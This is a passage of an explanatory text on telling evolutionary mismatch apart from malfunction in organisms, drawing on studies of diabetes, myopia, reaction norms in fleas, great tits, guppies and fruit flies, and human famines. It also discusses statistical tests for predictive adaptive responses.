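In O'Dea's 1984 study, Aboriginal Australians with type 2 diabetes lived as hunter-gatherers again for seven weeks. People with this disease have too much glucose in their blood because their bodies respond poorly to insulin and don't make enough of it to compensate. The participants lost weight, and their blood glucose fell. Their diabetes was therefore at least partly reversible within weeks, as we would expect from a mismatch but not from an irreparable defect.

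The study had no control group. It compared each participant's results after the seven weeks only with that person's results before, so other changes over the period, such as close medical attention, may have contributed to the improvement. A large improvement in an established illness is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but a control group would have shown how much to expect without the intervention.

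The bigger difficulty is that many things changed at once. People who hunt and gather eat different food, often eat less of it, and walk more. Weight loss usually improves type 2 diabetes, even on a diet of modern food, so the result doesn't show which part of the old way of life helped, or whether anything specific to it did. A more informative design would have had three groups: one living as hunter-gatherers, one staying at home as usual, and one staying at home but losing as much weight as the first group on shop-bought food. If the first and third groups had improved equally, the traditional foods would have had no effect on glucose beyond helping people lose weight.

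Even that result would be compatible with mismatch, because plentiful food and little need to move are themselves new conditions. Researchers would learn from it which feature of E2 is responsible, as they did for the mayflies by using black and white plastic sheets.

### More time outdoors

Short sight, or myopia, usually develops in childhood. The eye grows too long from front to back, so distant objects come into focus in front of the retina. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that mismatch is involved. Eyes evolved to develop outdoors, where things are at many distances, but many children now spend most of the day indoors looking at nearby things.

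School trials have restored some of children's lost outdoor time. In a trial in China by He and colleagues (2015), some schools added outdoor time to the day and others kept their usual timetable. Fewer children became short-sighted in the schools that added outdoor time, and later school trials broadly support this finding. These trials have control groups, so they are better evidence of an environmental effect than a before-and-after comparison.

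Trials that give children more time outdoors to prevent short-sightedness don't isolate the cause as well as the insect experiments do. A child who goes outside gets brighter light, looks at more distant things, and spends less time reading. Some children also became short-sighted despite the extra time outdoors. They may have needed more of it, or their eyes may have had some other problem, and we can't tell which from the number of new cases alone.

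Extra time outdoors mainly helps to prevent short-sightedness. An eye that has already grown too long does not shrink back to its proper length, so a short-sighted child who started playing outside every afternoon would still need glasses.

### Mismatch that looks like malfunction

A researcher who tested the outdoor hypothesis only on that twelve-year-old might well conclude that the eye had been faulty from the start. The restoration would have come too late, as it did for the jackdaw that had already imprinted on humans. The school trials provide the necessary control because they begin before most of the children are short-sighted and compare them with similar children who keep to the usual timetable.

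Researchers cannot always run this control. Lloyd and colleagues describe children in Romanian orphanages, where paid carers raised them collectively under a strict regime. The children had lower IQs, weaker attachments and delayed language, among other problems. If these problems persisted after years in a good family, that would not show that the children were born with them. Placing infants in such orphanages to test the cause would be unethical, but researchers can compare children who left at different ages. If those who left earliest do best, and the groups were alike to begin with, the orphanage is the likely cause.

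### Malfunction that looks like mismatch

The opposite mistake is possible when the earlier environment makes fewer demands on a broken part. Milk provides an example. Most mammals can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, as infants and lose the ability as they grow up. Lloyd and colleagues treat lactose intolerance in human adults as a mismatch, because this normal loss causes harm only where adults consume milk. Removing milk from the diet restores that part of E1 and stops the symptoms.

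A few people are born unable to make the enzyme that digests lactose. Their symptoms come from a malfunction, but giving up milk stops the symptoms just as well. An experimenter who only compared adults before and after they gave up milk would see the same recovery in both groups and call both cases mismatch.

A further control is to test directly whether the part performs its proximal function at the age when it evolved to do so. Adults with ordinary lactose intolerance could digest breast milk as babies, but people born without the enzyme lactase could not, even though breast milk was part of human infants' earlier environment.

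The same control applies to weight. Db/db mice, which have faulty leptin receptors, would get thinner if a researcher gave them as little food as a wild mouse finds in a bad season. Judging by weight alone, the researcher would then conclude that plentiful food had been the whole problem. Giving the mice leptin would reveal the remaining fault, because leptin reduces appetite in mice with working receptors but has no effect on db/db mice, even thin ones.

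## Reaction norms of one genotype across environments

Giving leptin to a db/db mouse reveals its defect, but only because researchers already know which receptor to test. When they don't know, they can measure the genotype's reaction norm, which is how its whole phenotype changes with conditions, and compare the individual in trouble with others of the same genotype.

### Measuring the curve

An animal develops only once, so researchers can't observe how it would have developed in another environment. Instead, they divide close relatives at random among several controlled environments, keep everything else the same, and plot the phenotype against the environment. Clones, such as those of water fleas, are the best substitutes because they share all their genes. Inbred lines, produced by many generations of mating between close relatives, are nearly as good. Full siblings differ more, so a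 curve for one family averages over several genotypes. Mothers can pass on effects of their own surroundings, as water fleas do, so it helps to raise a generation or two under identical conditions first.

The simplest curve is a straight line:

*z* = *a* + *bE*

Here *z* is the phenotype and *E* is the environment, such as the temperature. If *E* is measured as the difference from the average environment, *a* is the phenotype in average conditions. The slope *b* is the change in phenotype per unit of *E*, so it is zero for a constitutive trait. The crop-breeding method in *MMGS* (2026) fits an equation like this to each plant line, then predicts the intercept and slope from the genome as two traits.

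Two genotypes differ in phenotype by (*a*₁ − *a*₂) + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)*E*. If their slopes are equal, the difference is the same everywhere and the lines are parallel. If the slopes differ, there is a genotype-by-environment interaction, and the lines may cross, so that the taller genotype in one place is the shorter one in another. For many genotypes at once, the 2025 study *Assessing the Impact of Yield Plasticity on Hybrid Performance in Maize* splits each plant's measurement into four parts:

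*Y*ᵢⱼₖ = *g*ᵢ + *e*ⱼ + *η*ᵢⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼₖ

The four terms are the effect of genotype *i*, the effect of environment *j*, the interaction between them, and the amount by which plant *k* departs from what its genotype normally does in that environment. Breeders mostly care about the first three, but the last matters most for diagnosing a malfunction.

A genotype-by-environment interaction can depend on the scale of measurement. If one genotype's trait value rises from 10 to 20 between two environments and another's rises from 20 to 40, their slopes differ on the original scale, but the lines are parallel on a logarithmic scale because both values doubled.

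Two environments are rarely enough to describe a reaction norm, because many reaction norms are curved. McCracken, Buckle and Simons (2020), in *The relationship between longevity and diet is genotype dependent*, raised five genotypes of fruit fly on five diets, using more than 25,000 females. Genotypes differed substantially in how their lifespan responded to diet. Other researchers had reported that a restricted diet fails to lengthen life in some genotypes, but a comparison of two diets can miss the benefit, depending on where those diets fall on the curve. Flies on the richest diets lived longer when they had extra water, so thirst probably caused some of the apparent harm of rich food. Extra water did not restore their egg-laying, which suggests that the food itself also did some harm.

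Curves can also differ by sex and age. In *Sexually dimorphic effects of dietary sugar on lifespan, feeding and starvation resistance*, the median lifespan of female flies fell from 79 days on ordinary food to 49 days on food with eight times the sugar. Males lived longest on two to four times the ordinary amount. *The role of genetic variation in shaping phenotypic responses to diet* reports that differences between fly genotypes in their response to diet change with age, so a curve from young flies may not apply to old ones.

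### The optimum as a second line

A reaction norm shows the phenotype an organism produces in each environment, but not which phenotype would be best there. In *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010) add a second line for the best phenotype in each environment, *θ* = *A* + *BE*. Fitness falls with the squared distance between an organism's phenotype and this line. Plasticity helps a population most when the reaction norm's slope, *b*, is close to *B*, provided that being plastic does not itself reduce fitness much.

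An individual's distance from the optimum then has two parts:

*z* − *θ* = [*z* − (*a* + *bE*)] + [(*a* − *A*) + (*b* − *B*)*E*]

The first bracket is the individual's distance from its own genotype's curve, so a malfunction in one individual shows up there. The second is the curve's distance from the optimum, which reveals a mismatch after the optimum has moved.

In an invented example, one clone of water fleas grows helmets of length *z* = 14 + 4*E*, where *z* is a percentage of body length and *E* is the concentration of the predators' chemical signal. In the old pond, the best helmet length follows the same line. A flea leaves 50 − 5*E* − *d*²/8 offspring, where *d* is the difference in percentage points between its helmet length and the best one. The term 5*E* represents the harm that predators do even to a flea with the best helmet.

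In a new pond, a different predator releases the same chemical but can handle bigger prey, so the best helmet is now 22 + 4*E*. All the fleas in the table live at *E* = 2.

| Flea | Helmet | Clone's curve | Best helmet | Offspring | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured, old pond | 22 | 22 | 22 | 40 | Adaptive plasticity |
| Unarmoured, old pond | 14 | 22 | 22 | 32 | Malfunction |
| Armoured, new pond | 22 | 22 | 30 | 32 | Mismatch |

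The unarmoured flea and the flea in the new pond both fall eight points short of the best helmet, and both leave 32 offspring. A biologist who measured only helmets and offspring could not tell a malfunction from a mismatch. Raising more of the clone at *E* = 2 would distinguish the two. If nearly all of those fleas grow helmets between 20 and 24, a helmet of 14 suggests something has gone wrong in that one flea, while a helmet of 22 is normal for the clone.

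The armoured flea in the old pond also looks worse off than a flea in clean water, because it leaves 40 offspring instead of 50. But without its armour, it would leave 32 in the old pond. The armour follows the optimum and reduces the harm, as adaptive plasticity should.

A flea can also be on both lines and still do badly, because the best helmet for a given concentration is best only on average, and a good rule can produce the wrong one by chance.

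An individual may be off its genotype's curve without malfunctioning, because it experienced a different environment from the one the researcher measured, for instance in a corner of the tank that the chemical hardly reached. Researchers can also miss a malfunction when the whole genotype shares it. Every db/db mouse lies on the db/db curve, so researchers can detect the fault only by comparing the mice with other strains.

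Comparisons are also much less informative outside the range of conditions in which the population evolved. Chevin and colleagues explain that selection has had little chance to shape a reaction norm in environments the population rarely met, so it may take any form there. Some responses level off at a physical limit, and others may become exaggerated as the body loses its ability to regulate itself. A strange phenotype in extreme heat is therefore poor evidence that the animal was already defective, and tests for malfunction should stay within the range of conditions in which the population evolved.

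### Great tits and an earlier spring

Field biologists have measured both lines in a population of great tits in the Netherlands. These birds lay earlier in warm springs, so that their chicks are hungriest when caterpillars are most plentiful. Because a female breeds in several years, researchers can estimate her own reaction norm without clones.

Ramakers, Gienapp and Visser (2018), in *Phenological mismatch drives selection on elevation, but not on slope*, analysed laying dates from 1973 to 2016. They took the best laying date to be 33 days before the caterpillar peak, because chicks need the most food 33 days after the first egg is laid. For each degree of warming in early spring, the best date moved about 3.2 days earlier and the birds laid about 3.3 days earlier, so the two slopes were almost the same.

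However, the best laying date at any given early-spring temperature was about eight days earlier after 1987 than before. The birds' response to temperature had hardly changed, so they were now laying too late. In the middle of the study period, females that laid earlier also left more surviving offspring over their lives, as expected if the population as a whole was laying too late.

This is probably because birds and caterpillars respond to temperatures in different parts of the spring. Laying dates follow temperatures from mid-March to 20 April, but the caterpillar peak follows temperatures up to mid-May. If late spring warms more than early spring, a given temperature in March and April will be followed by an earlier caterpillar peak than before. The birds' plastic response is intact, but the temperatures they respond to no longer predict the peak correctly.

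This evidence has two weaknesses. Ramakers and colleagues' direct records of caterpillars begin in 1985, and they estimated the earlier peaks from temperature, so their optimum line for 1973 to 1987 is mostly a reconstruction. The line also depends on a reasonable assumption that the best laying date is 33 days before the food peak. The evidence of selection for earlier laying makes both weaknesses less worrying. That selection faded after 2001, perhaps because the best date had begun to vary more from year to year.

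The study also shows how easily researchers can find an interaction that isn't there. Earlier analyses of the same birds had concluded that females differ in slope. Ramakers and colleagues found that laying dates vary more in warm springs, and that when a statistical model handles this variation badly, it shows up as differences in slope between females. The estimated variance in slopes was 0.91 when they grouped the years by decade, as one earlier analysis had, but fell to 0.25, with an interval that reached zero, when they grouped the years by temperature.

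### Testing whether a response helps

Measuring an optimum is hard, and *Where is the optimum?*, a study of the seasonal timing of trees, notes that quantitative tests of whether plasticity is adaptive are rare. A response can happen reliably without being useful. A crowded plant may grow tall because height helps it reach the light, or because crowding disrupts its growth. Comparing tall and short plants in the same crowd doesn't show whether height helps, since a plant on slightly better soil may be both taller and more fertile. To find out, an experimenter has to produce both tall and short plants in both crowded and uncrowded conditions.

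Dudley and Schmitt (1996) tested whether growing taller in response to crowding is adaptive in *Impatiens capensis*, a North American woodland and wetland herb. Leaves absorb red light but reflect or let through most far-red light, so a plant with close neighbours receives less red relative to far-red. A pigment called phytochrome detects the change, and the stem grows longer. Dudley and Schmitt used artificial light to produce long and short seedlings, then planted both at high and low density in a natural population. Long plants had higher fitness than short ones at high density, but lower fitness at low density.

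Both halves of the result are needed to show that the plasticity is adaptive. If long plants had done better at both densities, always growing long stems would have been best, and the plasticity would have had no advantage. If short plants had done better at both, elongation would have been a harmful side effect of crowding.

Changing the light around a seedling can affect its leaves and branches as well as its stem, and these might have caused part of the difference. Schmitt and Dudley (1996), a review published the same year, also drew on mutant and genetically modified plants whose normal response to light is disabled. These plants have different side effects, but the evidence from them also indicates that plants do worse if they fail to elongate in a crowd or if they elongate when they have room. Filtering far-red light out of a crowded stand also suppresses elongation, even though the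 neighbours are still there. The plants are therefore responding to a signal, and are not simply stretched by a shortage of light or food.

Their review also reports that *Impatiens* plants from woodland populations respond less to the light signal than plants from a nearby open site when both grow in the same garden. A herb can outgrow other herbs but not trees, so elongating under a forest canopy probably gains it little. A weak response to shade may well be an adaptation in a woodland plant, though it could look like a defect in a plant from an open field. This is another reason to find out where a genotype evolved before calling its reaction norm faulty.

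### Guppies without predators

Researchers can't set thousands of traits by hand as Dudley and Schmitt set stem length. One alternative is to measure how a population's traits evolve after its environment changes, and use the evolved values as an estimate of the new optimum. If a trait's first plastic response was in the same direction as its later evolution, the response was probably helpful.

Ghalambor, Hoke and colleagues (2015), in *Non-adaptive plasticity potentiates rapid adaptive evolution of gene expression in nature*, tried this with Trinidadian guppies. They moved guppies from a river with many predators to two streams without the main predator, the pike cichlid, releasing 38 pregnant females and 38 males into each. A year later, after three or four generations, they collected descendants from both streams, along with fish from the original river and from a stream where guppies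 had long lived without cichlids. They bred all four groups in the laboratory for two generations. They divided each family of siblings, within a day of birth, between tanks with and without chemical traces of a cichlid that was eating guppies.

The team then measured gene activity in the brains of adult males from the amounts of 37,493 RNA transcripts, the working copies that cells make of their genes. For 135 transcripts, both introduced populations had evolved away from the source population in the same direction as the long-established population. For 120 of these (89 per cent), the source fish's plastic response to the absence of predators was opposite in direction to the evolved change. Ghalambor and colleagues concluded that most of this plasticity was non-adaptive, and that it had sped up evolution by leaving the fish further from the optimum and so under stronger selection.

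Mallard, Jakšić and Schlötterer (2018), in *Contesting the evidence for non-adaptive plasticity*, argued that the pattern could be an artefact. Let *S*₁ be a transcript's average expression in source fish raised with predator traces, *S*₀ the average in source fish raised without them, and *N*₀ the average in introduced fish raised without them. The plastic change is *S*₀ − *S*₁ and the evolved change is *N*₀ − *S*₀. Because *S*₀ appears in both with opposite signs, overestimating it raises the plastic change and lowers the evolved change. Even with no plasticity and no evolution, the two changes would have a correlation of −0.5 if the three averages had independent errors of equal size. Selecting the transcripts with the largest evolved changes strengthens the correlation, because those transcripts often have the largest errors in *S*₀.

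Ghalambor and colleagues had tried to allow for this by shuffling the labels on their samples many times, which keeps the shared term but destroys any real pattern. Their correlation of −0.82 was stronger than those in the shuffled data. But Mallard and colleagues generated random data with no evolution in them, and these data passed a similar shuffling test.

The guppy team made a better argument in its reply. Random data did not produce more transcripts with parallel changes than shuffled data did, whereas the real fish had 135 such transcripts, against a typical 6 in the shuffled sets. Mallard and colleagues could raise the number by adding random differences between populations. Those differences should also push many transcripts in opposite directions in the two introduced populations, but only one transcript in the real fish had diverged that way. In the simulations, 26 of the 400 settings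 met all four criteria the guppy team had relied on.

This makes it very likely that selection changed gene activity in the introduced fish. It supports the figure of 89 per cent less strongly, because errors in *S*₀ can still distort the comparison for transcripts that did evolve. Measuring the plastic and evolved changes with separate sets of source fish would remove the shared error, but there were only five samples per group from the source population, which left few to split.

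Van Gestel and Weissing (2018) argued in *Is plasticity caused by single genes?* that many genes may respond to one hormone, so 120 transcripts are not 120 independent pieces of evidence. In their model, the hormone's level is 0 with predators; without them, it is 1.6 in the source fish and 1.3 in the introduced fish. A gene with sensitivity *w* to the hormone then has a plastic change of 1.6*w* and an evolved change of −0.3*w*. Apart from noise, these changes have opposite signs for every gene, even though the two groups of fish differ only in the hormone's level without predators, which may have changed by chance. Ghalambor and colleagues replied that a single regulator would make the 135 transcripts rise and fall together across individuals, and that few of them did.

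The model also raises a doubt that this reply doesn't remove. Suppose 1.3 is the best hormone level without predators. The source fish's move from 0 to 1.6 then helped them greatly by bringing them within 0.3 of the optimum, and evolution only removed the excess. The plastic and evolved changes still have opposite signs, so a method that looks only at signs would call the response non-adaptive.

Later work separates these cases. *Genetic assimilation of ancestral plasticity during parallel adaptation to zinc contamination*, a study of a coastal plant that colonised polluted soil, distinguishes overshooting, in which the plastic response goes past the new optimum, from reversion, in which the new optimum is closer to the original level than to the plastic response. Reversion was the general pattern. *Evolutionary adaptations generally reverse phenotypic plasticity to restore ancestral phenotypes*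 reports the same pattern in cattle adapted to the Tibetan highlands. However, both studies calculate the plastic and evolved changes from a shared average, as the guppy study did. *Selection on adaptive and maladaptive gene expression plasticity during thermal adaptation* reduces this problem by choosing genes by their link with heat tolerance rather than by the size of their change.

*Plasticity, homeostasis, and evolution across timescales*, a later paper on the guppies, reports that the pattern reverses over longer periods of evolution in similar streams. So the direction of evolution in the first few generations may be a poor guide to the optimum. The *Impatiens* experiment was convincing because it measured how well plants did with and without the plastic response, and none of these comparisons does that for animals.

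### Hidden genetic differences

Genotypes with different slopes can look alike for a long time if the population lives near the point where their curves meet. When conditions change, the curves spread apart and differences appear that nobody had seen before. With *E* measured from the old average, the variance between genotypes is

*V*(*E*) = *V*ₐ + 2*EC* + *E*²*V*_b

where *V*ₐ is the variance in intercepts, *V*_b is the variance in slopes and *C* is the covariance between them. If *V*ₐ and *V*_b are both 1 and *C* is 0, the variance is 1 in the old environment and 17 at *E* = 4.

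Stabilizing selection, which favours phenotypes close to an optimum, can keep the variance small under the usual conditions. Biologists call this canalization. Decanalization is the increase in variance after a large change of environment. Lea and colleagues treat it as one form of mismatch, in a box of definitions reissued in a *Correction* (2025). Mismatch can also occur without decanalization, for example when a whole population carries the same harmful response, in which case a search for genetic differences would find nothing.

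Decanalization can make a mismatch look like a malfunction. A fly that dies young on a sugary diet may seem defective beside the flies that survive, even though it lies on its own genotype's curve. If its relatives live as long as any other flies on the old diet, the fly was not defective. Greater variance alone is weak evidence of decanalization, however. The formula gives the same increase whether or not selection had kept the trait stable, and a diet that doubles every fly's weight also doubles the spread.

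Pallares and colleagues (2023) looked for hidden genetic differences in the lifespan of fruit flies. They kept a genetically mixed population on either an ordinary diet or one with more sugar than flies eat in nature, and genotyped more than 10,000 adults. An allele, or gene variant, that shortens life should become rarer among the flies that live longest, so they compared allele frequencies at the start and end of adult life. They found thousands of alleles associated with lifespan, and about a third of them had effects that depended on the diet.

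Alleles that shortened life had often arisen recently, tended to have stronger effects on the sugary diet, and showed signs of past selection in wild flies. Together these results fit mismatch well, because a harmful new mutation might also do more damage on a bad diet but would be unlikely to show signs that selection had favoured it.

The figure of a third depends partly on the choice of thresholds. The team counted an effect as diet-dependent if it was clearly significant on one diet and missed a looser threshold on the other. An allele with equal effects on both diets can meet that condition by chance, so they checked the method with simulations and shuffled data. Across all tested sites, effects on the two diets were strongly correlated. Lifespan is also an imperfect measure of fitness. Selection may have favoured some of these alleles because they increase early reproduction, and they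 might shorten life on any diet. To show a mismatch for a particular allele, researchers would need to compare how it affects reproduction on each diet.

Bai, Shabbir and colleagues (2026), in *Outbred Drosophila populations reveal diet-dependent genetic effects on development time*, combined this kind of gene search with reaction norms. They measured several traits in inbred fly lines and found that development time was highly heritable and sensitive to sugar. They then searched for the genes involved in 16 genetically mixed populations. The associations were concentrated in a small part of the genome on the low-sugar diet and more spread out on the high-sugar diet. When they disrupted several of the candidate genes, the results supported a diet-dependent effect.

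Some of the variants were associated with late development on high sugar and relatively early development on low sugar. Bai and colleagues call them "thrifty-like", after the thrifty genotype hypothesis. They define the term by this laboratory pattern, which alone can't show that scarcity ever favoured these variants in the wild.

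## Comparing early-life and adult environments

An animal can develop under one set of conditions and spend its adult life under another. If it has a hard early life and later does badly, the hardship may have damaged it, or it may have developed normally for harsh adult conditions that it never encountered. These explanations are hard to separate because both predict poor health after early hardship. A reaction norm doesn't help much to separate them, because it plots a phenotype against one environment at a time. Researchers have to compare different combinations of early and adult conditions.

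### Forecast or damage

According to the predictive adaptive response hypothesis, early conditions serve as a forecast, so an organism that meets hardship early develops a phenotype suited to a hard adulthood. That phenotype helps the organism if adulthood is hard and harms it if adulthood is easy. *Seeing the Future* (Malani, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of meadow voles. Young that will grow up in the cold are born with thicker coats than those that will grow up in warmth, even when the womb was equally warm.

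The developmental constraints hypothesis, also called the silver spoon hypothesis, holds that early hardship does lasting harm whatever the adult environment is like. Fruit flies that get too little food while developing become smaller adults with less viable eggs. In some of these cases, the body may have given up later health to survive at all, so evidence for developmental constraints is not automatically evidence of malfunction.

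Some organisms adjust to present conditions without forecasting future ones. Malani and colleagues classify the water flea's helmet as this kind of adjustment, since it protects the flea straight away. If the predators later disappear, the helmet is as much of a burden as if the flea had forecast wrongly, so comparing early and adult environments can't distinguish an immediate adjustment from a wrong forecast. Sometimes the trait itself shows which it is, as in locusts, where larval conditions affect the form of the adult's wings, which are of no use to a larva.

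Hayward and Lummaa (2013) explain in *Testing the evolutionary basis of the predictive adaptive response hypothesis* that forecasting should evolve only where conditions vary and early conditions predict later ones well. A short-lived animal's forecast has to hold for only a few months, while a human fetus would have to predict conditions decades later.

### Four combinations of early and adult life

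The simplest design has four groups, one for each combination of a poor or good early life with a poor or good adulthood. Suppose a good early life adds 2 to some outcome, a good adulthood adds 1, and a match between the two adds 0.5.

| Early life | Adulthood | Calculation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 0 + 0 + 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Poor | Good | 0 + 1 + 0 | 1 |
| Good | Poor | 2 + 0 + 0 | 2 |
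| Good | Good | 2 + 1 + 0.5 | 3.5 |

A researcher looking for the benefit of matching might compare the two groups with a poor adulthood. The group with a poor start was prepared for it, but scores 0.5, while the group with a good start scores 2. Among individuals with a poor start, the matched group again does worse, scoring 0.5 while the mismatched group scores 1. The group with good conditions throughout does best, but it would do so even without a bonus for matching. Matching is beneficial in this example, but simple comparisons with the mismatched groups can't isolate the benefit.

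The bonus for matching appears only when all four groups are compared. The matched groups average 2 and the mismatched groups 1.5, a difference of 0.5. Malani and colleagues provide a table of predictions for pairs of groups, and one of its rules would give the wrong answer here. The rule is to reject a predictive adaptive response if the poor–poor group does no better than the poor–good group. This assumes that a good adulthood has no benefit of its own, but here that benefit is larger than the benefit of matching.

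Even the averages can be misleading. Suppose instead that everyone starts with 0.5, a good early life adds 1.5, a good adulthood adds 0.5, and having both adds another 1 because a strong body makes better use of good conditions. The four outcomes are the same as before, but nobody has gained anything by preparing for hardship. Multiplicative effects can also look like matching. If a good early life quadruples the outcome and a good adulthood doubles it, a baseline of 0.5 gives 0.5 with neither, 1 with only a good adulthood, 2 with only a good early life and 4 with both.

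### Regression tests for matching

Intermediate environments can separate some of these possibilities. Researchers who have them usually fit a regression, which here is an equation for the outcome *y* in terms of the quality of the early environment, *e*₀, and of the adult environment, *e*₁:

*y* = *a* + *b*₀*e*₀ + *b*₁*e*₁ + *b*₂*e*₀*e*₁

They then plot the outcome against adult conditions, with one line for a poor start and one for a good start. If *b*₂ differs from zero and the lines cross in the way the hypothesis predicts, they count this as evidence of a predictive adaptive response. A relaxed version of the test requires only that the line for a poor start be flatter.

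Malani and colleagues, some of whom had used this method, object that the equation cannot represent a benefit of matching. If matching helps, animals with the same early environment should do worse the further adult conditions move from the early ones, in either direction. But in the equation, each unit increase in *e*₁ changes these animals' outcomes by the same amount, *b*₁ + *b*₂*e*₀, so if a rise in adult quality harms them, an equal fall must help them. The objection doesn't apply to environments that truly have only two states, but these are rare. "Malnourished" and "well fed", for example, divide up a continuous range of food intake.

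Their alternative puts the size of the mismatch, *m* = |*e*₁ − *e*₀|, directly into a quadratic equation:

*y* = *c*₀ + *c*₁*e*₀ + *c*₂*m* + *c*₃*e*₀² + *c*₄*m*² + *c*₅*e*₀*m*

If developmental constraints affect the outcome, it should rise with *e*₀ when *m* is held fixed, so *c*₁ + 2*c*₃*e*₀ + *c*₅*m* should be positive. If matching is beneficial, the outcome should fall as *m* grows when *e*₀ is held fixed, so *c*₂ + 2*c*₄*m* + *c*₅*e*₀ should be negative.

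If stronger individuals make better use of plentiful resources, the usual test would give a positive *b*₂, which researchers might mistake for a predictive adaptive response. In the quadratic test, the gains from improved conditions and the losses from equally large declines cancel out, provided that both are equally common, so the size of the mismatch has no effect.

Malani and colleagues compared the tests on 130,201 simulated worlds, each with its own rule for how early conditions and mismatch affect the outcome. They applied each test to 2,000 simulated individuals per world.

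| Test for a matching effect | Found it where it existed | Found none where none existed |
|---|---|---|
| Usual equation, lines must cross | 59% | 72% |
| Usual equation, slopes must differ | 79% | 57% |
| Usual equation, outcome must fall with mismatch | 10% | 74% |
| Quadratic equation, outcome must fall with mismatch | about 90% | about 71% |

The comparison somewhat favoured the quadratic test, because the simulations counted a world as having a matching effect if the outcome fell with *m* on average, which is what that test measures. Malani and colleagues use a broader definition, which requires only that a good start become more valuable as adult conditions improve, and *b*₂ tests that directly. Only about 2 per cent of the simulated worlds had a matching effect, so by these figures about 94 per cent of the quadratic test's positive results were wrong. Nobody knows how common such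 effects are in nature.

No choice of equation fully solves a further problem. Adult quality is early quality plus the change between them, so researchers cannot vary one of the three while holding the other two fixed. Malani and colleagues conclude that a study can usually test only two of the three effects, and they leave out the direct effect of adult conditions. In a version of the worked example that adds intermediate environments, with improvements and declines equally common, their test estimates the benefit of matching correctly. But it puts the benefit of a good early life at 3 instead of 2, because that estimate includes benefits that came from a good adulthood.

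### The Dutch famine

People exposed in the womb to the Dutch famine of 1944–45 grew up with adequate food. In *Women exposed to famine in early gestation have increased mortality*, Wiegersma, Roseboom and de Rooij (2024) followed 989 men and 1,002 women born around that time, of whom 500 had died. They compared people exposed in early, middle or late gestation with people born before the famine or conceived after it. Women exposed in early gestation had higher mortality up to age 76.

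The damage and mistaken-forecast explanations both predict that people with a poor start and a good adulthood will do worse than people with good conditions throughout. Malani and colleagues point out that this is the only comparison possible with the Dutch cohort. Following the cohort for longer cannot separate the two explanations, because the cohort lacks people who went hungry as adults, both with and without hunger before birth.

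The importance of early gestation may slightly favour damage as the explanation. Mothers who went hungry early in pregnancy had food again well before giving birth, so a fetus that used the latest information to predict its future environment should have revised its prediction. But it may have been unable to if the relevant organs had already formed.

Mortality at 70 is also a poor test of a claim about fitness, because natural selection could have favored a forecasting mechanism that shortened lives in old age.

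### Finnish harvests

Finnish data provide one of the comparisons missing from the Dutch data. Hayward, Rickard and Lummaa (2013), in *Influence of early-life nutrition on mortality and reproductive success*, studied two farming parishes during the famine of 1866–68, when the annual death rate more than quadrupled from about 2 per cent. They knew the rye and barley yields around the time of each person's birth, and the best yields were four times the poorest. If poor early nutrition prepares people for scarcity, those born in bad years should have coped better with the famine than those born in good years.

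People born in years of poor harvests coped worse with the famine. Among 1,593 women and girls, the chance of surviving it was over 10 per cent higher for those born at the best combined yields than for those born at the worst. Among 1,643 men and boys, the chance was over 8 per cent higher for those born at the best rye yields than for those born at the worst, though this estimate was less than twice its standard error. Married women born when barley was plentiful were also more likely to have a child during the famine, but there was no such difference among married men.

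Selective survival makes this result more convincing. Bad early years tend to kill the frailest children, so the survivors should be hardier than average, which would have made a poor start look beneficial. However, most of the extra deaths came from infections such as typhus and dysentery, which a thrifty metabolism may not protect against.

Hayward and colleagues call this the most definitive test yet of one of the hypothesis's strongest predictions. It is strong evidence against the idea that people born in bad years have a net advantage in a famine. But the poor–poor group also does far worse than the good–poor group in the worked example, where matching helps. Whether a response is adaptive depends on how people with a poor start would have done without it, and comparing them with people who were well fed as babies can't show that. The *Impatiens* experiment could, because it put both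 long and short plants into each environment.

Hayward and Lummaa covered all four combinations with records from four Finnish parishes between 1751 and 1877. They measured conditions by local infant mortality, spring temperature and, in one parish, crop yields, and tracked the yearly survival of 4,251 children and about 2,000 adults. Matching never had the predicted benefit. In the one case where early and current temperatures seemed to interact, children born around cold springs were especially likely to die in later cold springs. This is the opposite of the prediction, so it would not count as a predictive adaptive response even under the relaxed test. But women's chance of giving birth did not vary with current conditions, so the records provide little evidence on whether matching helps reproduction. They also could not test for benefits before birth or in the first year of life, when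 a forecast would be easiest to get right.

EarthSky reports research on Finns born into landless families. Among those born when both crops were below their median, only 50 per cent of men and 55 per cent of women had any reproductive success, compared with 97 and 95 per cent of those born when both crops were above it. The differences were generally absent in landowning families, which suggests that food or wealth was responsible, rather than something else about those years.

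Early hardship doesn't explain every harm. *Mothers facing greater environmental adversity experience increased costs of reproduction* compares Finnish women who lived through the famine before adulthood, during their reproductive years or later. According to *The Legacy of the Great Hunger*, each child shortened the mother's life expectancy by about half a year if she was exposed during her reproductive years, but not if she was exposed during development. This looks like a direct effect of adult conditions, which the quadratic test leaves out.

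### Baboons, deer and laboratory rodents

Rosenbaum, Malani and colleagues (2025), in *Testing early life effects frameworks*, applied the quadratic test to real data for the first time. They used records of 295 wild female baboons in Amboseli, Kenya, from 1974 to 2023. They measured early conditions by the rainfall in a female's first year and her mother's dominance rank at her birth. They then examined whether she conceived in a given month, whether a pregnancy ended in a live birth, and whether the infant survived to 70 weeks. Because rank and rainfall change during adulthood, the team could compare years in the same female's life that matched her early conditions to different degrees.

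Neither early-life rainfall nor its mismatch with adult rainfall predicted any outcome. Infant survival averaged 74 per cent, and was about 10 percentage points lower for females born to mothers near the bottom of the hierarchy than for those born to mothers near the top. Females also lost more infants when their rank differed more from their rank at birth. Neither result is strong. The false discovery rate, which accounts for the number of tests, was 0.095 for rank at birth and 0.441 for change in rank.

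Both results also have other possible explanations. Daughters inherit their mothers' rank, and in the infant-survival data the correlation between rank at birth and adult rank was 0.71, so low adult rank may have caused the harm. Females often rise in rank when a group short of food splits up, and may fall when they are sick or injured. Any of these events could endanger an infant even if the mother had not prepared for the wrong rank.

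An earlier study of the same population found that females born in a drought had more trouble conceiving when drought returned, which the researchers took as evidence of developmental constraints. That study had 50 females, classified years as drought or no drought, and used the usual equation. Rosenbaum and colleagues think both the data and the method contributed to the difference between that result and theirs. Their own null result covers only fertility. Early adversity clearly shortens baboons' lives, and lifespan explains 80 to 90 per cent of the variation in how many offspring females raise.

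In roe deer, a matching effect can appear without any preparation. When early conditions are harsh, mostly high-quality females survive. In a later hard year, they do better than females born in good conditions, a group that still includes weaker animals. A researcher who saw only the adults would conclude that the harsh early conditions had prepared the survivors for the hard year.

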